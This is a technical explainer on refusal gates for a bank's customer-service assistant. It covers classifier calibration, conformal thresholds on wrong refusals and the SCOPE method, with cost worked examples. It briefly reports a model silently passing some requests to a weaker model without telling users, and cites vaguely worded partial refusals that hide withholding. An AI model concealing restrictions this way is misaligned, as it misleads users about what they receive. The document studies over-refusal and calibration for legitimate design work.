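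The participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. So if the bank estimated r and ε1 from satisfaction ratings, it would underestimate the harm of wrong answers. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to disclosure. Partial compliance, the kind of refusal people liked best in the study by Zheng and colleagues, was deliberately vague and never stated that the assistant was withholding anything.

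Hiding a restriction can provoke complaints when users discover it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 model passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling users. After researchers complained, the company apologised, made the switch visible and promised developers a reason for each refusal. That restriction concerned competition and national security, but a bank's customers could just as easily resent not being told about a restriction on the bank's assistant.

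A deployer can disclose that a topic is off limits without explaining why. In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. The assistant should tell customers that it can't discuss the subject, and it may infer that the airline does not want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. Here the airline made the scope rule because of doubt about the answer, so telling customers that the weather is out of scope is accurate but may not give the whole reason.

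The combined rule can also refuse a message when neither reason would be enough alone, as it does for the message with a g of 1.8 and an r of 0.3. Doubt about scope contributes 0.8 of that message's score of 1.1, so a gate that reported the larger contribution would show the customer a refusal saying the question was not about banking, even though it is 83% likely to be a banking question. The bank should base the wording on whether the message is probably about banking, and here it should offer to pass the customer to its staff.

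The main argument against giving reasons is that they help people get round the restriction. A user who learns that the scope check stopped a request knows to disguise the subject. The bank can limit this by naming the reason in general terms and keeping the scores and thresholds private.

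## Refusal scores and their calibration

The bank's rule of refusing when p is above 0.2 works only if p is correct on the bank's own traffic. Most gates start from some other number, which may come from a separate classifier, the model's internal activity, a token the model has learned to produce before refusing, or the model's own statement of how sure it is. Few of these numbers can be used directly as probabilities, but a bank with labelled messages can often convert them.

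### Classifiers that take the system prompt as input

A new assistant has no traffic to learn from. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write the data instead: more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user's message, half on topic and half off. They trained two small models on a subset. Their cross-encoder processes the system prompt and the message as a single text, while their bi-encoder turns each into numbers separately and then compares them. They tested both on 17,201 held-out pairs, along with several simpler methods:

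| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests | – | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Similarity between prompt and message | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Recall is one minus the leakage rate. The similarity score ranks messages fairly well, but at the threshold the researchers set, 58% of off-topic messages got through.

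Precision would be lower at the bank, where only one message in ten is out of scope. GPT-4o mini's results imply that it flagged about 5% of on-topic messages. On the bank's traffic, it would wrongly refuse about 470 messages a day and correctly refuse 990, a precision of 68%. The cross-encoder's precision would fall to about 92%.

Both trained models did worse on data from other sources. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.72 for the cross-encoder and 0.83 for the bi-encoder. These scores are hard to interpret because Chua and colleagues paired the requests with randomly chosen system prompts. A harmless request for a recipe is off topic for a healthcare assistant, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct. But the cross-encoder also missed 32% of the harmful requests, which few specialised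 assistants should answer.

The Singapore agency has used its off-topic gate internally since September 2024, usually with a cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6.

A score also has to measure what the assistant is meant to refuse. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a detector that compares each message with examples already graded for harm. When the researchers declared medical questions off limits, the detector blocked almost none of them until they replaced the examples and the policy with ones about medicine.

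### Probes and fine-tuned models

Yunis and colleagues at IBM compared fine-tuning, Circuit Breakers, probes and other ways of restricting a model. They took most of their prompts from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, summarising an article and working out what a program does. Training normally used 2,048 prompts to accept and 2,048 to reject. They then tested the model on new prompts from the accepted tasks, new prompts from the rejected tasks, and prompts from kinds of task in neither set, which it should also reject.

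In one experiment, Mistral 7B had to accept six kinds of language task and reject maths and programming. In another, the two groups changed places. The average refusal rates were:

| Method | Language tasks in scope: wrongly refused | Unfamiliar tasks refused | Maths and programming in scope: wrongly refused | Unfamiliar tasks refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
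| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Preference training teaches the model to favour a good reply over a bad one for each prompt. Every trained method refused at least 95% of requests of the kinds it had learned to reject, so the main difficulty was unfamiliar requests. If all the bank's out-of-scope messages were unfamiliar, the bank would lose 2,070 units a day with the probe at the first experiment's rates and 640 at the second's. With fine-tuning, it would lose 2,970 and 1,920. With only a system prompt, it would lose 4,320 at the second experiment's rates, more than the 4,000 it would lose with no gate. However, results varied widely between tasks, and the probe's 19% has a standard deviation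 of 21 percentage points.

Yunis and colleagues found that the variety of the rejected examples mattered more than their number. When they drew the same number of prompts from more kinds of task, fine-tuning became much better at refusing unfamiliar requests. Circuit Breakers did relatively well with little variety. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. A bank should therefore collect a few examples each of poems, homework, medical questions and so on, instead of thousands of programming requests.

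The probe averages the model's internal activations over the message at each layer and passes these averages to a small neural network. That network can produce a score, but Yunis and colleagues report only its final decisions, so 19% and 91% are its results at a single threshold. A bank could raise the threshold to reduce over-refusal. Other gates that use internal activations learn from in-scope examples alone. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes one and advises setting its threshold on representative in-scope traffic. A later section covers another, SCOPE.

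### Refusal tokens

A model can also produce a refusal score as part of its reply. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with either a special refusal token or a special answer token. The score is the probability of the refusal token. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system inserts the refusal token and the model usually goes on to refuse. The deployer can change how strict the model is by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the model.

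The researchers tested this on 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Training with the token raised the F1 score from 0.918 to 0.940, even without a chosen threshold. They also tried a separate token for each of five reasons to refuse. Setting a threshold of 0.1 for two of these tokens raised the refusal rates in their categories from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With one token for all five reasons, the wrong refusal rate at the same threshold was 22.8%. A bank could use one token for out-of-scope requests and another for questions the assistant cannot answer, but it would need its own training examples because none of the five reasons was a deployer's scope rule.

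Those examples should include allowed requests that resemble the forbidden ones. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events it could not know of, it also began refusing about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Adding similar but answerable questions to the training data prevented this.

The model's reply doesn't always match the token before it. In one test, the model answered after 29 of 1,048 refusal tokens and refused after 46 of 323 answer tokens, so the bank should measure its error rates on finished replies.

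### The model's stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is requires no training, but the confidence it states is often poorly calibrated. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. When nearly all messages have the same score, no threshold can separate them.

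Larger models vary in how well calibrated they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. These figures concern whether an answer is correct, so a bank would have to ask the model how likely a message is to be in scope and check the replies against labelled messages, as it would with any other score.

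### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows whether a score is calibrated. The bank sorts labelled messages into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), then plots the share of messages in each bin that are out of scope against the bin's average score. If the score is calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. If they lie below it, the scores are too high.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

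ECE = sum over bins of (messages in bin ÷ all messages) × |average score − share out of scope|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for an out-of-scope message and 0 for an in-scope one. A message with a p of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if it is out of scope and 0.81 if it is in scope. Lower is better for both measures, but the Brier score also improves when a gate is better at telling the two kinds of message apart.

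To see the difference, take the four groups into which the bank's three settings divide its traffic, and suppose that three gates score them as follows:

| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 890 messages, 90% out of scope | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 500 messages, 28% out of scope | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 490 messages, 8% out of scope | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 8,120 messages, 0.2% out of scope | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
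| **AUC** | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.5 |
| **ECE** | 0 | 0.066 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.090 |
| **Daily cost if the gate refuses above 0.2** | 690 | 980 | 4,000 |

Score B ranks the messages as well as score A but is badly calibrated, so with a threshold of 0.2 the assistant also refuses the group in which only 8% of messages are out of scope. Score C is 0.1 for every message. It is perfectly calibrated, because a tenth of all messages are out of scope, but it can't be used to decide which messages to refuse.

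A guard model with a low published ECE may still give the bank inaccurate probabilities, because studies often calculate ECE from the model's confidence in its verdict. A p of 0.2 and a p of 0.8 both count as 80% confidence, the first that a message is in scope and the second that it is out of scope. Suppose a model scores equal numbers of messages at 0.2 and 0.8, and 10% of the first group and 70% of the second are out of scope. The verdicts are right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% on average, so this ECE is zero even though both probabilities are wrong. The bank should calculate ECE from p itself and look closely at the bins around its threshold.

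### Calibration of existing guard models

Most evidence on calibration comes from guard models, which label messages or replies as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' messages and 11.4% for models' replies, and Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Several models had 90% to 100% confidence in most of their classifications. On messages written to get round safety rules, WildGuard was accurate but poorly calibrated, with an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

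Newer models can also rank unsafe text well but have poorly calibrated scores. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own LLaDA-Guard with 12 others. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe text best, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1%, against 92.7% for LLaDA-Guard. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher, at 0.138 against 0.088, and it did worse than LLaDA-Guard at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

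When a guard model reasons before its verdict, its score can become less useful. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, that guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard gives its verdict without reasoning and produces graded scores, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%.

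Scores can also be too cautious. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) describes a model that extracts facts from police crash reports and gives probabilities too close to the middle of the range. This wouldn't change the order in which someone using the probabilities checked the reports, but adding them up to count crashes would give too high a total. A bank that estimated its daily leaks by adding up p would have the same problem.

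### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to calibrate the scores. It converts each score p to its log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back to a probability. If T is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5. When T is 2, for example, 0.95 becomes 0.81. The bank chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled messages.

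Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of messages by score or any decision at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change many decisions at a threshold of 0.2. With a temperature T of 2, any message that previously scored above 0.059 now scores above 0.2, so the gate refuses it.

Na used a single temperature to reduce the non-reasoning guard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. In Jain and colleagues' study, a temperature of 2 reduced the ECE of one version of the refusal token from 13% to 8%, but reduced another's only from 27% to 23%. A temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit another. When Liu and colleagues applied a temperature fitted on XSTest to other datasets, the average ECE on users' messages fell only from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard and from 28.5% to 26.3% for the first Llama Guard.

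Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with an observed frequency and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The usual method sorts the labelled messages by score and gives each a 1 if it is out of scope and a 0 if it is not. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no values are out of order. For example, suppose there are five messages, sorted from lowest score to highest, and only the third and fifth are out of scope. Their values start as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and end as 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.

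The final value of 1 comes from a single message, which shows why isotonic regression needs more data than temperature scaling. At the bank, a random sample of 1,000 messages would include only about 100 from the two groups on either side of the threshold. The bank can label extra messages with scores in that range without biasing the result, because choosing messages by score does not change the out-of-scope share at each score.

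Researchers can also build calibration into training. *UniGuard* (2026) penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence because a human reviewer can handle the uncertain cases. This would suit a deployer with reviewers, but the bank's gate must either answer or refuse. If a message is 10% likely to be out of scope and an underconfident gate scores it 0.25, the gate refuses someone who is probably a customer. The bank's threshold already accounts for the harm of leaks, so raising the score as a precaution would count that harm twice.

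### Correcting for the out-of-scope share

Half of Chua and colleagues' training pairs were off topic, but only a tenth of the bank's messages are. A score calibrated on their data is therefore too high for the bank's messages, even if the classifier is good.

The correction uses odds. Let s be the score on half-and-half data. Since the two kinds of message are equally common there, the odds s ÷ (1 − s) equal g, the likelihood ratio from the previous section. As before, multiplying g by the bank's odds of 1 to 9 gives the correct odds:

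p ÷ (1 − p) = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [π ÷ (1 − π)] = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ 9

A score of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. Dividing by 9 gives odds of 0.167, or a probability of about 0.14, which is below the bank's cutoff of 0.2, so the bank should answer the message. The cutoff itself has odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 9 gives 2.25, which corresponds to an original score of about 0.69.

The same calculation shows what a cutoff on the original score implies at the bank:

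| Cutoff on the half-and-half score | Actual probability at the bank | Implied cost of a leak, in wrong refusals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 7% | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.6 | 14% | 6 |
| 0.69 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1 |

A cutoff of 0.5 treats a leak as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, as does giving security and usefulness equal weight, so neither choice is neutral. The Singapore agency's usual range of 0.4 to 0.6 would be too strict for this bank. It may still be right for the agency, which based the range on studies of its users and has different traffic and different consequences for errors.

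A gate trained on equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope messages would give the bank's traffic score B in the earlier table. Dividing the odds of score B by 9 turns it into score A and reduces the daily cost from 980 units to 690. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and the correction must lower that score to 0.1. If the training data had a different mixture, the bank would first divide the score's odds by the odds of an out-of-scope message in that data.

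Lek and colleagues' model compares how well a text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe", then converts the ratio to a probability by explicitly treating the two labels as equally common. They note that the real proportions are often unknown, but a bank can estimate them from its message logs. If it labels 1,000 random messages and finds 100 out of scope, the true share is probably between 8% and 12%, which puts the right cutoff for a score that assumes equal proportions between 0.65 and 0.74.

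Batch calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tested, needs no labelled messages but would make the bank's scores worse. It divides the probability of each label by that label's average over a batch of messages, which pushes the results towards an even split. It would turn score A into score B. On SimpleSafetyTests, a dataset of only unsafe prompts, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%.

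The correction works only if the score was calibrated on its training data and the bank's messages differ from that data only in the proportion that are off-topic. Synthetic off-topic messages may be easier to recognise than real ones, such as a customer's request to translate a letter. Labelling a random sample of the bank's messages and fitting the probabilities to those labels corrects for both differences, at least until the traffic changes.

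### Chow's rule with wrong probabilities

Even a score that is calibrated over all traffic can be wrong for particular kinds of message. Suppose the bank's gate gives 300 messages a p of 0.25, and 75 of them are out of scope, as they should be. But 200 look like card questions, of which 30 (15%) are out of scope, and 100 look like mortgage questions, of which 45 (45%) are. A single threshold has to treat all 300 alike:

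| Decision | Wrong refusals | Leaks | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse all 300 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| Answer all 300 | 0 | 75 | 300 |
| Answer the card messages, refuse the mortgage ones | 55 | 30 | 175 |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't help if the bank applies them to all messages together, because both assign the same new probability to messages with the same score.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, analysed this problem for Chow's rule. In their example, two classes overlap, and the estimated probability there is too high for one class and too low for the other. The rule then accepts some cases it should reject and rejects some it should accept. Raising the threshold corrects the first mistake but worsens the second. No single threshold gives the best decisions, but using a higher threshold for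 the class with the overestimated probability and a lower one for the other does.

They proved that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This is a weak guarantee, because using the same threshold for every class is one of the options. Finding better thresholds is harder. Their algorithm starts by rejecting nothing, then repeatedly raises whichever threshold gains the most accuracy per extra rejection, until it reaches the user's limit on rejections.

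Fumera and colleagues compared separate thresholds for each class with a single threshold on images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using two classifiers that sorted 5,820 pixels into five types of land. Separate thresholds were more accurate at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same pixels that they used to measure accuracy. This overstates the accuracy of both rules, probably more for five thresholds than for one.

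*On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (2019) describes how to learn the rejection rule directly, without estimating probabilities. This avoids calibration, but if the rule is learned for one set of costs, the bank may have to retrain it when the costs change. With calibrated probabilities, the bank only has to change the threshold.

Separate thresholds for a few large categories are a reasonable compromise for most banks, provided the bank chooses the thresholds using one set of labelled messages and tests them on another.

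## Conformal limits on wrongly refused requests

To use a threshold of 0.2, the bank needs correct probabilities, and checking them takes labelled messages of both kinds. A limit on wrong refusals requires less. Suppose the bank decides that its gate may refuse at most 5% of in-scope messages. Split conformal calibration turns this limit into a threshold using in-scope messages alone:

1. The bank fixes its refusal score. Nobody retrains the classifier or edits its prompt after this point.
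2. It draws 999 random in-scope messages that played no part in building the score, and scores them.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
4. It sets the threshold at the 950th score, and the gate refuses any message that scores higher.

The gate will then refuse a new in-scope message with probability at most 5%. In general, for n calibration messages and a limit of α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up.

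The added 1 matters when messages are few. With 20 messages, the plain 95% mark is the 19th score, and a new message has a 2 in 21 chance (9.5%) of exceeding it. The formula picks the 20th score instead, which lowers the chance to 4.8%. With fewer than 19 messages, the formula points past the end of the list, and the method can keep to a 5% limit only by refusing nothing.

### The rank argument

Adding the new message's score to the 999 others makes a list of 1,000. The gate refuses the new message only if at least 950 of the other scores are strictly lower. At most 50 scores in the list can meet that condition, because they must be in positions 951 to 1,000 when the list is sorted from lowest to highest. If the messages are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of those 50 is at most 5%, and exactly 5% if there are no ties.

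Exchangeability enters only at the words "equally likely". The rest is counting, and holds for any numbers at all.

The way the bank collects its calibration messages can break exchangeability. If it reuses the classifier's training messages, they will tend to score lower than new ones. *ConformalGuard* also warns that confirmed legitimate examples are rarely a random sample. Suppose the bank's present gate uses the same score and already refuses the top 5% of in-scope messages, and the bank takes its 999 calibration messages from those the gate answered. The new threshold would refuse that top 5% plus 5% of the rest, a total of 9.75%, or about 880 wrong refusals a day instead of 450.

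A gate that scored messages at random would still meet the 5% limit, but it would refuse only 5% of out-of-scope messages. With 450 wrong refusals and 950 leaks a day, the bank would lose 4,250 units, more than the 4,000 it would lose with no gate. The limit doesn't restrict leakage, so the bank has to measure leakage on out-of-scope messages.

Many papers state the same rule with a conformal p-value, which is (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) ÷ (n + 1). If 29 of the 999 calibration messages score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 0.03, and the gate refuses it because 0.03 is below 0.05. This p-value means that at most 3% of in-scope messages would look this unusual, not that the message has a 3% chance of being in scope.

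### What one calibration set guarantees

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. The bank draws only one and uses it to judge every message. If that set happens to contain few high scores, the threshold will be too low, and the gate will refuse too many customers every day until the bank recalibrates.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the distribution of the rate that the bank will actually get. Only the order of the scores matters, so they can treat the scores as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 950th smallest of 999 such numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters 950 and 50. The realised false-refusal rate is one minus this number, so it follows a beta distribution with parameters 50 and 950. Its mean is 5%. The middle 95% of possible rates depends on the size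 of the calibration set:

| Calibration messages | Position of threshold | Realised false-refusal rate | Wrong refusals a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99 | 95th | 1.7% to 10.0% | 150 to 900 |
| 999 | 950th | 3.7% to 6.4% | 340 to 580 |
| 9,999 | 9,500th | 4.6% to 5.4% | 410 to 490 |

With 999 messages in each calibration set, about 48% of sets lead to a wrongful refusal rate above 5%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this rate across calibration sets, while the tail of its distribution shows how often a set leads to too high a rate.

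To be 95% confident that the realised rate of wrong refusals is at most 5%, the bank should set the threshold at the 961st score instead of the 950th. The average rate is then 3.9%, or about 350 wrong refusals a day, but more out-of-scope messages get through.

This stronger guarantee requires messages that are independent draws from the same traffic, and exchangeability is not enough. Suppose someone shuffles a fixed list of 1,000 messages, uses the first 999 for calibration and sends the last one to the gate. The messages are exchangeable, so across shuffles the gate refuses the last one 5% of the time. But the first 999 determine which message is left, so for any given calibration set the chance of refusal is either 0 or 100%.

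Sharing a calibration set is also a problem when the bank combines evidence from several messages, for example to judge whether one user is mostly off topic. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that the shared set makes the p-values depend on one another, which invalidates some standard methods of combining them, such as Fisher's. It proposes a stricter p-value that is valid for the particular calibration set but detects fewer outliers.

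### Groups of customers

The 5% is also an average across customers. Suppose 270 of the bank's 9,000 in-scope messages are in Polish. The gate could refuse 20% of those and 4.5% of the rest, and the overall rate would still be about 5%.

Conformal coverage can be close to its target overall but miss it within particular subjects. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested sets of candidate answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. Within medical subjects, however, one model's coverage ranged from 81% to 96% in English and from 78% to 96% in Arabic. The lowest figure, for surgery in Arabic, is based on 128 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

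Speakers of less common languages are an obvious group to check. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages to three commercial classifiers, and counted a request as handled automatically if the classifier's confidence was at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. When a classifier correctly understood a request in both English and another language, the English version was still more likely to reach the threshold, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. The study did not test refusals based on scope, but a scope score could easily have the same weakness. Yao and colleagues also cite a conformal classifier that met its 90% coverage target overall but covered only 77.5% of Somali texts.

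The usual remedy is to sort the calibration messages into groups and set a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then applies within each group, provided the bank chose the groups before it looked at the calibration scores. But a random sample of 999 messages would include only about 30 in Polish. The threshold would be the highest of those 30 scores, and the realised rate of wrong refusals for Polish speakers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 12%. The bank should therefore label extra Polish messages, which doesn't weaken the guarantee because each language has its own threshold.

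Separate thresholds equalise only wrong refusals. If the score separates in-scope from out-of-scope messages less well in Polish, more out-of-scope messages in Polish will get through. Yao and colleagues found something similar when they gave each language its own conformal threshold. Every language met the 90% target on average, but the gap between English and the worst-served language in the share of requests handled automatically grew from 30 percentage points to 51, partly because gpt-6-luna rounds its probabilities. Translating the requests into English and keeping the original threshold of 0.9 worked better, cutting the average gap to about 1 point. The bank might therefore try translating messages before scoring them.

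Ordinary group thresholds also require groups that do not overlap. If the bank sorts messages by language and by subject, a Polish speaker's mortgage question belongs to two groups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari and Wu, 2025) extends the guarantees to overlapping groups and to messages that belong only partly to a group.

Conformal limits on wrongly refused requests cannot be extended to every individual message. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove this for inputs so varied that none recurs, and their argument also applies to a gate. For example, a request for a limerick about cheese could be in scope at some imaginary bank, but so rare that a calibration set almost never includes it. A method that guaranteed a 95% chance of answering it at that bank would have to do the same at the real one, because the calibration data would look identical. The same argument applies to every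 other message, so the gate would have to answer nearly everything.

### Scores with few values

A bank that asks a language model for a score may find that the model uses only a few round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*'s tests on phishing and spam, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 39,935 emails only 11 different scores, and GPT-4o gave them 10. Each method had to keep the share of legitimate emails it flagged below 1%:

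| Scorer | Different scores | Legitimate emails flagged: tuned threshold | Conformal threshold | Bad emails caught: tuned threshold | Conformal threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same results as the tuned threshold for the two larger models, since neither method can separate inputs that have the same score. The conformal threshold stayed within the limit on wrongly refused requests every time, but with GPT-4o it missed almost half the bad emails.

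The table probably overstates the conformal method's advantage a little. The tuned thresholds came from a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, enough that chance alone is unlikely to have turned a rate of 1% into 4%. The tuned threshold for Claude may have equaled a score that multiple emails shared, so that all of them were flagged. A more careful rule for ties might have avoided much of the overshoot without any conformal theory.

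A finer score helps more than a better threshold. The researchers averaged three varied runs of GPT-4o, which produced 105 different scores and caught 73% of bad emails while flagging 0.5% of legitimate ones. Breaking ties at random caught 80%, but 17% of decisions depended on the random draw, so a bank's customer could send the same question twice and get an answer only once.

*ConformalGuard* recommends calibrating with at least 1,000 legitimate examples. With 100, BERT still wrongly refused less than 1% of legitimate requests on average, but the rate varied enough to exceed the limit with some calibration sets.

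### SCOPE: a conformal gate inside the model

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies split conformal calibration to the bank's problem of refusing out-of-scope requests before the model writes anything. Like the probe of Yunis and colleagues, its gate uses the model's internal activations. The gate adds about 1.5% to the time the model takes to process a message.

The first step is to select a layer of the model. For each layer, the researchers train a linear probe on the activations at each message's last token, using in-scope messages and a development set of out-of-scope ones. They keep the layer whose probe has the highest AUC on other messages from the same development set. Earlier methods mostly used the final layer, where differences in subject may be harder to detect.

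In the second, conformal step, Li and colleagues score in-scope messages that they held back for calibration and set the threshold to limit wrong refusals to 5%. For M calibration messages, they state a bound of 5% + 1/(M + 1), which is slightly looser than the rank argument gives. It comes to 5.1% for 999 messages and 6% for 99. The extra term would cover someone who used the plain 95% mark and forgot to add 1 to M when calculating the rank.

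In practice, the share of in-scope messages refused ranged from 1.1% to 8.6% across five datasets. The beta distribution predicts this kind of variation for small calibration sets, and small test sets add further variation.

The same comparison includes thresholds tuned on the ROC curve, which come with no guarantee. With the bank's traffic and costs, the tuned thresholds would have cost less than the conformal ones on four of the five datasets. On newsgroup posts, the conformal gate refused 4.5% of in-scope messages and every out-of-scope one, which would cost the bank 405 units a day. The tuned gate refused no in-scope messages and 93.4% of out-of-scope ones, which would cost 264. A 5% limit allows the gate to refuse 5% of in-scope messages, whether or not those refusals prevent any leaks. A bank with a good score should therefore consider a lower limit.

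### Evidence from a stream of messages

SCOPE's third step is an e-process, a running total of evidence about a stream of messages. It tests whether the gate refuses the stream more often than it would refuse in-scope traffic, and does not affect the decision on any single message.

The test works like a bet against the claim that the stream of requests is in scope. The stake starts at 1. Each refusal multiplies it by p₁ ÷ ε, and each answer multiplies it by (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − ε), where ε is the bound on the in-scope refusal rate and p₁ is a higher refusal rate that the tester picks in advance. Li and colleagues mainly used a p₁ of 0.30. With that value and an ε of 5.1%, a refusal multiplies the stake by 5.88 and an answer multiplies it by 0.74.

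If the gate refuses exactly 5.1% of the stream, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. This holds however long the tester watches, even if he checks after every message and stops when he likes. When the stake reaches 100, SCOPE certifies that the gate is refusing the stream more often than in-scope traffic would explain. Three refusals at the start are enough, since they raise the stake to just over 200.

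A p₁ of 0.30 suits streams that are mostly out of scope. With that value, the stake tends to grow only if the assistant refuses more than about 15% of messages. The bank's middle setting refuses 13.9% of all traffic, so the stake would usually shrink. With a p₁ of 0.10, the stake would reach 100 after roughly 100 messages. But the bank already knows that some of its traffic is out of scope, so it would learn more by running the test on messages from a single user or a single web page.

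The 1% figure also requires the gate in use to refuse at most 5.1% of in-scope messages, but the split conformal limit holds only on average over calibration sets. If the bank's set happened to give a realised rate of 6.4%, ordinary banking questions would raise the e-process's average stake by about 7% per message, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. The bank could instead use the 961st score as its threshold and accept the small remaining chance that the rate exceeds 5.1%.

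### Six boundary tests

Li and colleagues tested the gate on six boundaries. They also replaced the linear readout with others that use the same layer, including one based on Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a message's activations lie from the centre of the in-scope ones, allowing for how much those vary in each direction. All the gates had a 5% limit:

| In-scope messages | Stream tested | Refused by linear readout | Refused by distance |
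|---|---|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | German–English translation data | 100% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Pairs of sentences from a reasoning benchmark | 40% | 0% |
| Travel queries from CLINC150 | Banking queries from CLINC150 | 94% | 92% |
| Messages with 38 banking intents | Messages with 39 other banking intents | 4% | 18% |
| Messages with the same 38 banking intents | 500 rewrites of in-scope banking messages | 13% | 100% |
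| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% |

Refusals are correct in the first four tests and wrong in the last two.

The linear readout did well when the subject changed from travel to banking. If the bank's gate refused 94% of out-of-scope messages, it would leak 60 a day, as it does at the middle setting. The readout failed when in-scope and out-of-scope messages were both about banking, with an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance. If the gate refused only 4% of out-of-scope messages, it would leak 960 a day, and the total cost would be 4,290 units, more than having no gate.

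Both figures matter to a bank, because its out-of-scope messages include requests for poems as well as for advice on which mortgage to take. Suppose 900 of these messages a day are on unrelated subjects and 100 resemble proper banking questions. At these rates, 54 of the unrelated messages would leak, along with 96 of those that resemble banking questions. Most leaks would then be plausible financial questions, and a customer might act on the answers.

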